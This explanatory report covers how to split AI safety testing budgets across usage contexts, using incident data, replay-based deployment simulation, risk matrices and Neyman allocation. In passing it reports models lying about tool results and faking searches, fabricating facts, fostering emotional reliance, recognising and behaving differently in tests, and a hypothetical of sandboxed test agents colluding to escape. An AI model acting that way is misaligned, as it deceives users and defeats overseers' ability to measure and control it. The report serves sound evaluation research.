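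Slow, private harms are the most likely to be missing from the record. Jiao and colleagues warn that sexualisation outranks emotional dependency in their data partly because dependency builds up in private and rarely produces an event that could be reported. One of their cases is a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months and then died by suicide. That relationship was recorded because he died, and similar relationships that end less terribly, or haven't ended, mostly do not appear in the data.

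Databases also differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. There is no agreed rule on whether a model fault that affects a thousand people counts as one incident or a thousand. AI also lacks a widely used system for reporting near misses, unlike more mature high-risk industries.

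Developers can see failures that never reach the news, but their automatic monitoring misses some failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

This matters little if the aim is to find failures, because a single well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible, and an evaluator can write tests for it without knowing how common it is. It becomes a problem when evaluators divide the budget according to a database's percentages.

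### Deliberate misuse

Malicious actors appear most often in the incident collections, but Sharma and colleagues removed malicious users from their sample and OpenAI's crisis figures cover different behaviour, so the conversation studies can't show what share of use is misuse. That share is probably very small, but one user can harm many people. Jiao and colleagues describe students in Almendralejo, Spain, who used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through group chats. The girls had never used the app, so a survey of its users about their own experiences would have missed them.

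If, hypothetically, one conversation in 100,000 were a serious attempt at misuse, a proportional random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing even one. For such attempts to cause as much expected harm as acute distress does in the running example, each would have to succeed and have a severity of 5,000, 50 times the score for failing a person in distress. A single insulting image is unlikely to be that severe, but a fraud scheme with thousands of victims or a successful attack on a hospital's network could plausibly be.

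A few users could account for much of the harm, but incident counts can't establish this. A database entry seldom shows how many accounts were involved, or how many other people tried the same thing and failed. Misuse also violates the expected-harm formula's assumption that a context's share of use and its failure rate are separate quantities. Attackers look for requests that work and repeat them, so discovering a weakness can raise both.

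### Harm during internal testing

Harm can also occur in a context with no public traffic. For example, a developer might run a cybersecurity evaluation in which several hundred agents, each supposed to be isolated, try to break into practice systems. If the agents found a way to communicate and work together, they might escape the test environment and attack a real company's computers.

The agents used in internal testing serve no customers. If the developer measures use as a share of public conversations, internal testing has a share of zero, so its calculated expected harm is also zero, however severe a failure would be. A proportional split of the budget would then give it no tests. To avoid this, the developer has to list internal testing as a separate context and count the agents' runs as use.

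Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this failure, because a single agent has no other agent to exchange messages with. A developer that runs more tests on agents that can attack computer systems learns more about them, but also gives them more chances to escape and cause harm.

### How concentrated the harm is

The studies of conversations agree that some serious risks are concentrated in a small part of use, but a domain with a high rate does not necessarily contain most of the cases. Software development makes up about 40% of Claude conversations, and less than 1% of those have moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Per 10,000 conversations overall, software would contribute 20 such cases if its rate were 0.5% and four if it were 0.1%. Relationships and lifestyle has a rate of 8%, so it would contribute 16 cases if it made up 2% of conversations and 40 if it made up 5%.

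Combining the sources does not produce a table of expected harm, because they use different units and categories. OpenAI counts messages with signs of suicidal thinking, Sharma and colleagues rate whole conversations by topic, and the databases list events involving many kinds of AI. No source gives the share of use, the failure rate and the severity for the same context. If an evaluator took the share from OpenAI, the failure rate from a test made of hard cases and the severity from MIT's ratings, the result would not describe any real group of users.

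The evidence supports giving relationship, health and crisis conversations more tests than would be proportional to their share of use. It also supports testing misuse, even though misuse probably makes up very little of a random sample. How many more tests these contexts should get depends on failure rates that the developer will have to measure itself.

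## Testing in proportion to actual use

Engineers tested telephone systems in proportion to use decades before language models existed. OpenAI now does something similar by replaying old conversations with a new model.

### Operational profiles

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, used the term "operational profile" for a list of every operation a program performs and the probability of each. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends dividing tests according to those probabilities. If a deadline then cuts testing short, the operations people use most will have had the most tests.

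In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives a worked example based on a real AT&T call-forwarding product. The testers had 500 test cases and gave 17% of them, or 85, to the operation "process fax call". Musa took each operation's probability of use from an earlier release, a similar system, or the business case managers had written to get the product approved.

Suppose a tester runs n tests in all, with nᵢ of them in context i, where the failure rate is pᵢ. The fraction of tests expected to fail is

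Σ (nᵢ/n) × pᵢ

The overall failure rate in testing matches the failure rate in the field if each context's share of the tests, nᵢ/n, equals its share of use. Otherwise the two rates usually differ. In the running example, if each of the four contexts got 2,500 tests, about 1.9% of all the tests would fail, more than four times the 0.44% failure rate that users experience.

If a developer knows each context's share of actual use, it can correct for an uneven split of tests across contexts by weighting the results. A random sample of real conversations requires neither weighting nor a list of contexts. Uses that nobody thought to list appear in the sample about as often as they occur.

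The prediction depends on an accurate profile. In *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), Bell Labs engineers describe using a profile to test a large industrial system. The system's reliability in the beta test differed from what they expected, which they attributed to a difference in operational profile. In the running example, suppose people in acute distress made up 3% of conversations instead of 1%, and coding made up 58% instead of 60%. The overall failure rate would be 0.54%, about a fifth higher than predicted, but the expected harm would more than double.

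The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls service in the field the best testing information, because it is real use and costs nothing beyond collecting the data. A developer has no such record for an unreleased model, but it has one for the previous model.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses that record. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

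1. From recent conversations with the current model, OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
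4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. The fraction of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

If OpenAI adjusted its graders after release, it couldn't tell a bad forecast from a change in grading.

The first step picks individual messages, so a conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to be chosen as one with a single message. This helps the test reach long conversations, where Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment tends to grow. But the new model writes only one reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones, so the replay can't show whether the new model would have led the user to the same point. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

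Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate speech, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool results. They left out business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with file attachments and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts are weak evidence about those cases.

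### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared forecasts for nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, 27 in total. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted 8 correctly and the challenging prompts 9.

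Challenging prompts can mislead evaluators about how a model's safety changes in real use. For help with violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies to these prompts rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. In real use, the rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation correctly predicted a fall. For extremism, none of the models failed on the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction.

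A cruder forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4 the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't know before release which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only for those. But if they always forecast no change, they will get no warning of an increase.

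Six of the 20 categories show how mixed the results were.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

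The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it did not predict a roughly 2.5-fold increase in replies that encourage emotional reliance.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The simulation was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its rate. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour, and found the audit would have caught it before release. This is the only test of the audit so far, because they knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period, and the behaviour was fairly common.

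The GPT-5.4 forecasts were only partly made in advance. OpenAI registered a first set before the release in March 2026 and replaced it in April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After looking at them, the team found an error in each of the two baselines, and correcting these errors made the simulation look worse.

### Where the errors come from

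A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old prefixes ÷ rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes ÷ real rate)

The first ratio holds the model and the simulated environment fixed, so it reflects only the change in conversations. The second holds the model and the kind of conversation fixed, so it reflects only the change in environment. The two errors can partly cancel.

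Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. In the running example, an error of that size would put the estimate of the overall failure rate at 0.29% or 0.66% when the true rate is 0.44%. Both estimates differ from the true rate by more than the sampling margin of 0.13 percentage points. More replays would shrink the sampling margin but not correct errors caused by a faulty environment.

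Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools in replays of about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

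To check how realistic the simulations were, another model compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it judged to be real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sample contained only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and others may be harder to imitate. The method still gives developers a way to test internal use, which a sample of public conversations leaves out.

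### Replays with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could substitute for those logs. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the resulting rates with those in ChatGPT.

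Although the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, 95% of the forecasts based on them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is a wide range, since a forecast of 0.1% would be compatible with a real rate anywhere from 0.009% to 1.1%. Typical errors were smaller. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

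Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

For six categories related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing tool results, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Ratios like this can become huge when a rate is close to zero, but these categories were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for small counts. This is probably because WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

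An evaluator could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common in an ordinary chatbot, but it would be a poor basis for allocating tests of a coding agent. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors because they had OpenAI's real rates, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

### Tests that models recognise

Realistic tests also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about how people oversee it.

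| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model.

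These replays used GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations. In a forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model. A new model might detect this, a possibility the experiment did not test.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests it recognises can't correct the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails 2% of the time in real use and 0.5% of the time when it knows it is being tested. If it recognises every test, 10,000 tests will put its failure rate very close to 0.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 100 unrecognised tests has a standard error of 1.4 points, so on average its estimate is about as close to the truth as one from any number of recognised tests, and the developer can improve it by running more unrecognised tests.

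Models are recognizing evaluations more often. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

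It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic found signs that it had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result.

Models might behave better when they know they are being checked. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

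OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and found that all six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its performance when the stated purpose was correct and lowered it when the purpose was wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a security incident and found that believing a situation is simulated can also accompany worse behaviour.

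An artificial test can be biased in either direction, so a developer can't correct its result by adding a standard safety margin. The developer can instead compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, or start from real conversations.

### What a proportional sample misses

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, it would happen about ten times a week. If the developer saw no failure in the million replays, its upper bound on the failure rate would be three per million, 30 times the true rate. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

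The audit for new misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold. Williams and colleagues assumed it would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. On that assumption, finding nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic rules out rates above about 0.003%. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 2,900 times in every 100 million replies.

New uses have no past traffic to replay. If a developer lets its assistant make purchases for the first time, its old conversations will contain no purchases that went wrong. Users also bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and their requests change with the news and the time of year. Williams and colleagues think using the most recent conversations would reduce the resulting error. But a sample from May would contain few of the tax questions that Anthropic saw in April, so a developer preparing for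 the next tax season would need older conversations too.

For these reasons, OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing alongside it.

Even common failures are hard to measure in a small context. In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 tests go to people in acute distress. If five of them fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate there runs from about 2% to 11%. At the upper end, failures there would cause more than twice the harm that the table in the running example assumes, and at the lower end less than half. To give this context 3,000 tests under a proportional split, the developer would have to run 300,000 tests in all, 30 times its budget. Musa didn't follow the profile strictly either. He based the frequency of each operation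 in his tests mainly on use, but adjusted it for critical operations.

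## Weighting contexts by how bad a failure would be

Musa's adjustment for critical operations gave a few dangerous functions more tests than how often they are used would justify. Risk-based testing applies that idea to the whole test plan. Engineers estimate how likely each part of a system is to fail and how much damage the failure would do, then test the riskiest parts earliest and most thoroughly. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), which introduces the 29119 series of international testing standards, recommends this approach for software in general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) applies the series to AI systems.

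### From risk scores to tests

The standards leave most of the details to each organisation. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (Großmann, Felderer et al., 2019) describes a procedure, SmartTesting, that supplies them. Engineers list the items that could fail, then estimate the probability that each is defective, often from past defects, and the impact if it is. They compute each item's risk value, sort the values into levels and write a test strategy for each level. Under a similar method, PRISMA, a high-risk item may get more test cases, stricter criteria for ending testing or more experienced testers.

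*Certified Tester Advanced Level Test Management* (2024), a syllabus from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, advises test managers to make effort proportional to risk. The factors it lists as raising impact include safety, financial loss, legal penalties and how often people use the feature. The expected-harm formula already counts frequency of use as share of use, so a developer who also included it in severity would count it twice.

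In the running example, people in acute distress account for 1% of use, 11% of failures and 71% of expected harm. The table shows the 10,000 tests split by share of use, and by expected harm with two severity scores for the distress context.

| Context | Share of failures | Tests by share of use | Tests by expected harm, distress scored 100 | Tests by expected harm, distress scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
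| Coding | 14% | 6,000 | 90 | 240 |
| Everyday writing and questions | 34% | 3,000 | 210 | 600 |
| Health and personal advice | 41% | 900 | 2,570 | 7,170 |
| People in acute distress | 11% | 100 | 7,130 | 1,990 |

Changing that score moves more than 5,000 tests out of the distress context, most of them to health advice, which becomes the top priority. The two contexts rank equally at a distress severity of 36, where the five distress failures do as much harm as all 18 health failures. Colleagues therefore disagree about the ranking only if their scores fall on opposite sides of 36, as 20 and 50 do but 50 and 100 don't. It helps to find this point before debating the exact score.

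The ranking also depends on the failure rates. The developer can measure those more precisely by running more tests, but more tests won't determine whether the severity should be 10 or 100.

### Why multiplied scores can mislead

Few developers have figures as exact as those in the example. According to ISTQB, testers typically rate likelihood and impact on scales such as "very low" to "very high" and combine the ratings in a table called a risk matrix. These scales are ordinal, meaning they rank items without showing how far apart they are. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

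*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the weekly leak would get a higher severity rating and so rank first. Yet the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

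The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the developer scores likelihood as 1 for fewer than 10 failures per 10,000 conversations, 2 for 10 to 100, and 3 for more than 100. Suppose it also scores severities of 1, 10 and 100 as 1, 2 and 3. Health advice then scores 2 × 2 = 4 and acute distress scores 1 × 3 = 3, so health advice ranks first even though acute distress has almost three times the expected harm.

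Part of this error comes from multiplying the scores. Each step on these scales stands for roughly a tenfold increase, so the scores behave like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Adding the scores gives both contexts a 4, which is less misleading but doesn't help the developer choose between them. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, favours logarithmic scales because they better distinguish hazards whose risks differ widely in size.

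No choice of scale removes the problem entirely. As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, points with the same risk lie on a curve in a plot of probability against impact. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so their edges can't follow the curve, and some points in a higher-rated cell have a lower risk than some points in the cell next to it.

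Cox worked out which risk matrices meet the minimal requirements of separating the highest risks from the lowest and having no sudden jumps between them. Only one arrangement of a three-by-three matrix with three priority levels qualifies. It gives the least likely events the lowest priority, however severe they are, so a developer who relied on it would test for rare catastrophes last.

Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The running example partly fits this pattern, since the distress context has the fewest failures and the highest severity.

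A developer can avoid much of this by not turning numbers into ratings. Shares of use and failure rates are quantities that it makes sense to multiply, even when the estimates are rough. Severity has no natural unit, but the developer can ask how many coding failures would be as bad as one failure with a person in distress, which gives a ratio instead of a rating. An answer of 100 is still a judgement, but it has a definite meaning that other people can dispute.

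### What goes into severity

Many published scales have a narrow range. *HALF* (2025), a fairness evaluation for language models, gives severe, moderate and mild areas of use weights of 3, 2 and 1 in its overall score. If the running example used 3 for distress, 2 for health and 1 for the rest, the distress context would have the same expected harm as everyday writing. People who think a failed reply in a crisis is far more than three times as bad as a clumsy letter need a wider scale. *HALF* also lets the category depend on the setting. For example, it moves translation into the severe category when the text is an asylum application or a patient's consent form.

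A severity score should reflect whether the harm can be reversed, how many people it reaches, and whether they agreed to the risk or can seek redress. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong legal deadline, which costs her $200. If six in ten such tenants get the money back, the average lasting loss is $80. If a landlord uses the same model to write a letter to 500 tenants, the same mistake could cost each of them $200. If none of them recovers the money, perhaps because they don't know that a model wrote the letter, the total loss from that one failure is $100,000, or 1,250 times as much.

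The calculation leaves out consent. The first tenant chose to ask a chatbot, while the 500 did not, and some people would weight harm to them more heavily for that reason alone. It also leaves out losses that money can't repair, such as an injury or a death.

Redress should lower the score only if it works. Krisper makes a similar objection to failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lowers a risk's score when the failure is easy to detect, even though detection alone doesn't reduce the hazard. A "report this reply" button doesn't make a failure less severe unless somebody reads the reports and can remedy the harm.

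A user's circumstances also affect how much harm a failure does, and a developer has to decide where to count them in the expected-harm formula. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely a reply is to harm a particular user on a scale from 1 to 7, and rates severity separately. Advising someone with no income to take on a large debt gets a 7 for likelihood. The formula's failure rate covers only the model's behaviour, so the chance that a bad reply leads to harm belongs in severity. Counting vulnerability in both the failure rate and severity would exaggerate its effect.

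Giudici and colleagues explain that the MIT incident tracker rates each kind of harm separately for direct, indirect and inferred severity, which makes 30 ratings per incident. Reducing them to one score means deciding how much lost privacy is as bad as a physical injury, and readers can't tell from the score alone how such choices were made.

The score also depends on whose losses count. ISTQB's list includes damage to a company's reputation and lost income alongside safety. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast two standards for which risks a company should disclose, one based on what matters to its investors and the other on what matters to the people it affects. In one of their cases, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or after. A severity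 scale based on the developer's own losses could also miss such a harm.

A developer that refuses to set weights still makes a value judgement. If it splits tests by share of use, it treats a conversation with a suicidal person as no more important than one about a spreadsheet. It is better to write the weights down, score harm to the company separately from harm to other people, and show how the split of tests changes under weights that critics would choose.

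### Expected harm, catastrophes and minimums

People who agree on every severity score can still disagree about how to use the scores. Ranking by expected harm counts an injury equally whether it comes from a rare disaster or a common mistake. If the numbers are right, a developer that always chooses the option with the lowest expected harm will tend to do the least total harm over many decisions. Following any other rule means accepting more total harm in exchange for something else.

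One objection to weighting by expected harm is that common minor harms can outweigh grave ones. If a tenth of all conversations contained an annoyance with a severity of 0.5, the total would be 500 per 10,000 conversations, the same as for people in distress. A defender can reply that 0.5 is too high for an annoyance, but with any score above zero, enough annoyances will still add up to 500. Someone who believes that no number of annoyances is as bad as a death has to reject adding harms up this way.

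The opposite problem is that one speculative catastrophe can dominate the total. Suppose a disaster has a severity of 10 billion. If it happens once in a billion conversations, it adds 100,000 units of harm per 10,000 conversations, more than 99% of the total. If it happens once in a trillion, it adds 100 units, about an eighth of the total. Nobody can tell those two rates apart by testing conversations, so how the budget is split would depend on a guess.

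There is a good argument for dealing with catastrophes first, whatever their estimated probability. An irreversible disaster can't be compensated for, and the developer may have no later release in which to apply the lesson. The rule also doesn't require estimating the probability, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. It resembles what ISTQB calls a depth-first approach, in which testers work strictly in order from the highest risk to the lowest.

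Testing for catastrophes could continue indefinitely, because no affordable number of passed tests rules out a failure rate of one in a billion. A developer therefore has to cap its spending on these tests. A cap is safer for dangers that depend on a capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, because the developer needs to measure the capability only once.

A minimum allocation also protects against wrong estimates. When tests are split by expected harm and distress is scored 100, coding gets only 90 tests. If an update had raised the failure rate in coding tenfold, to 1%, there would be a 40% chance that all 90 tests would pass and the developer would go on believing that coding needed little attention. Minimums are also fairer to small groups of users, who would otherwise rely on a model that nobody had tested for them.

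Suppose each of the four contexts gets at least 500 tests, and the developer divides the other 8,000 in proportion to expected harm. Coding then gets about 570 tests, enough that they would miss the tenfold increase only 0.3% of the time. The distress context still gets about 6,210. If its severity were rated 10 instead of 100, it would get 2,090 and health would get 6,240. The minimum therefore keeps coding from getting too few tests, but the split between distress and health still depends heavily on the disputed severity rating.

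ISTQB's breadth-first approach sets a minimum by giving every risk one test before any gets a second. That makes more sense for ordinary software, which usually gives the same result each time. For a model whose replies vary, one passed test only rules out failure rates above 95%. A useful minimum has to be much larger, but even 500 tests for each of 3,000 contexts would come to 1.5 million tests.

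A developer could combine these rules by setting aside a fixed amount of expert time for catastrophic capabilities, guaranteeing each broad context a minimum, and dividing the rest of the budget in proportion to expected harm.

### When a high-risk context needs few tests

A test is useful for a decision only if its result is uncertain and could change what the developer does, so high risk alone doesn't justify more tests. Suppose that releasing a feature with a serious fault would do 1,000 units of harm, and that holding the feature back would deprive users of 200 units of benefit whether or not it had the fault. A perfect test would let the developer release the feature only if it didn't have the fault.

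| Chance of a fault | Better choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | Release | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% | Either | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 60% | Hold back | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 99% | Hold back | 200 | 198 | 2 |

The test is worth most at 20%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. The risk is highest at 99%, but the test is nearly worthless there because the developer should hold the feature back anyway. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less than this, and a test is worth running only if its value exceeds its cost.

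Severity still matters because it changes which uncertainties are worth resolving. If the fault would do 10,000 units of harm, the balance point falls from 20% to 2%. For a feature with a 1% chance of a fault, the value of a perfect test rises from 8 units to 98.

RACOMAT, a security testing tool that Großmann and colleagues describe, can prioritize untested elements that have the greatest effect on overall risk or whose likelihood is most uncertain.

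In the running example, the first 100 conversations with people in distress are enough to show that the model needs repair, and running another 7,030 would not change that. The extra conversations might still reveal other faults, but if the aim is to show that the context is acceptable, the developer should save most of them until after the repair.

A test also has to be strong enough to affect the decision. If a developer would withhold a model over a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation, 10,000 conversations without a catastrophe aren't enough to justify releasing it, because they only rule out rates above about 0.03%. The developer would do better to spend the money on measuring whether the model can cause the catastrophe, or on safeguards that would limit the damage.

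## Splitting a budget to estimate how often a model fails

Expected harm helps evaluators decide which contexts deserve attention. An evaluator who has the narrower aim of estimating one number as precisely as possible, such as the fraction of all conversations in which the model fails or the average harm per conversation, can calculate the best split of the budget.

### Where one more test helps most

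Survey statisticians worked out the method for sampling people. They sort the population into groups called strata, sample each group separately, and weight its result by its share of the population. In the running example the strata are the four contexts, and the estimate is

estimated failure rate = Σ (share of use × failure rate observed in the context)

Because the weights correct for an uneven split, the evaluator is free to choose whichever split gives the smallest random error. Suppose context i has share of use wᵢ, gets nᵢ tests, and has outcomes with standard deviation σᵢ. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

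variance = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ

One more test in context i lowers this variance by wᵢ²σᵢ² / [nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)]. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always giving the next test to the context with the largest reduction produces the best split for any budget. At that split the reductions are nearly equal everywhere, so wᵢσᵢ/nᵢ is about the same in every context, and

nᵢ ∝ wᵢσᵢ

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. When a test can only pass or fail, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. This is close to √p when failures are rare. To estimate harm instead of the failure rate, the evaluator multiplies each σ by the severity of a failure.

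| Context | Standard deviation of one test | Proportional split | Best split for the failure rate | Best split for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.032 | 6,000 | 3,454 (35%) | 494 (5%) |
| Everyday writing and questions | 0.071 | 3,000 | 3,854 (39%) | 551 (6%) |
| Health and personal advice | 0.140 | 900 | 2,295 (23%) | 3,281 (33%) |
| People in acute distress | 0.218 | 100 | 397 (4%) | 5,674 (57%) |

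If tests differ in price, the evaluator should compare the reduction in variance per dollar. With a cost of cᵢ per test, the rule becomes nᵢ ∝ wᵢσᵢ/√cᵢ. Suppose the evaluator has $10,000 to estimate harm. Each distress conversation costs $25 to test because it needs a clinician, while the others cost $1 each. The best plan includes 347 distress tests and 1,003 health tests. The distress tests use 87% of the money, even though there are far fewer of them than before.

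### Why the gain is small for failures and large for harm

For the plain failure rate, the best split lowers the standard error from 0.066 to 0.055 percentage points, a 30% cut in variance. The standard deviations differ by a factor of seven, but the context with the largest standard deviation accounts for only 1% of use. It contributes 11% of the variance under a proportional split, so extra tests there can't reduce the total much.

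For harm, the standard error falls from 0.022 per conversation under the proportional split to 0.0038, a 33-fold reduction in variance. The true value is 0.070, so the proportional split's estimate could easily be wrong by half. Its 100 distress conversations account for 96% of its variance. Each failure among them raises the estimated harm by 100 units per 10,000 conversations, when the true total is 701. With 5,674 distress conversations, each failure raises it by less than 2.

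The greatest possible gain over a proportional split is 1 divided by the smallest share of use, which is a factor of 100 here. An evaluator would get this gain only if all the variation were in the distress context.

The best split for estimating harm is less extreme than a split by expected harm, which would give distress 7,130 tests and coding 90. This is because Neyman allocation weights each context by roughly the square root of its failure rate, rather than by the rate itself. A tenfold error in a guessed failure rate therefore changes a context's weight only about threefold. The weight is still proportional to the severity score, so if distress scored 10 instead of 100, its share of the harm split would drop from 57% to 12%, and health would get 67%.

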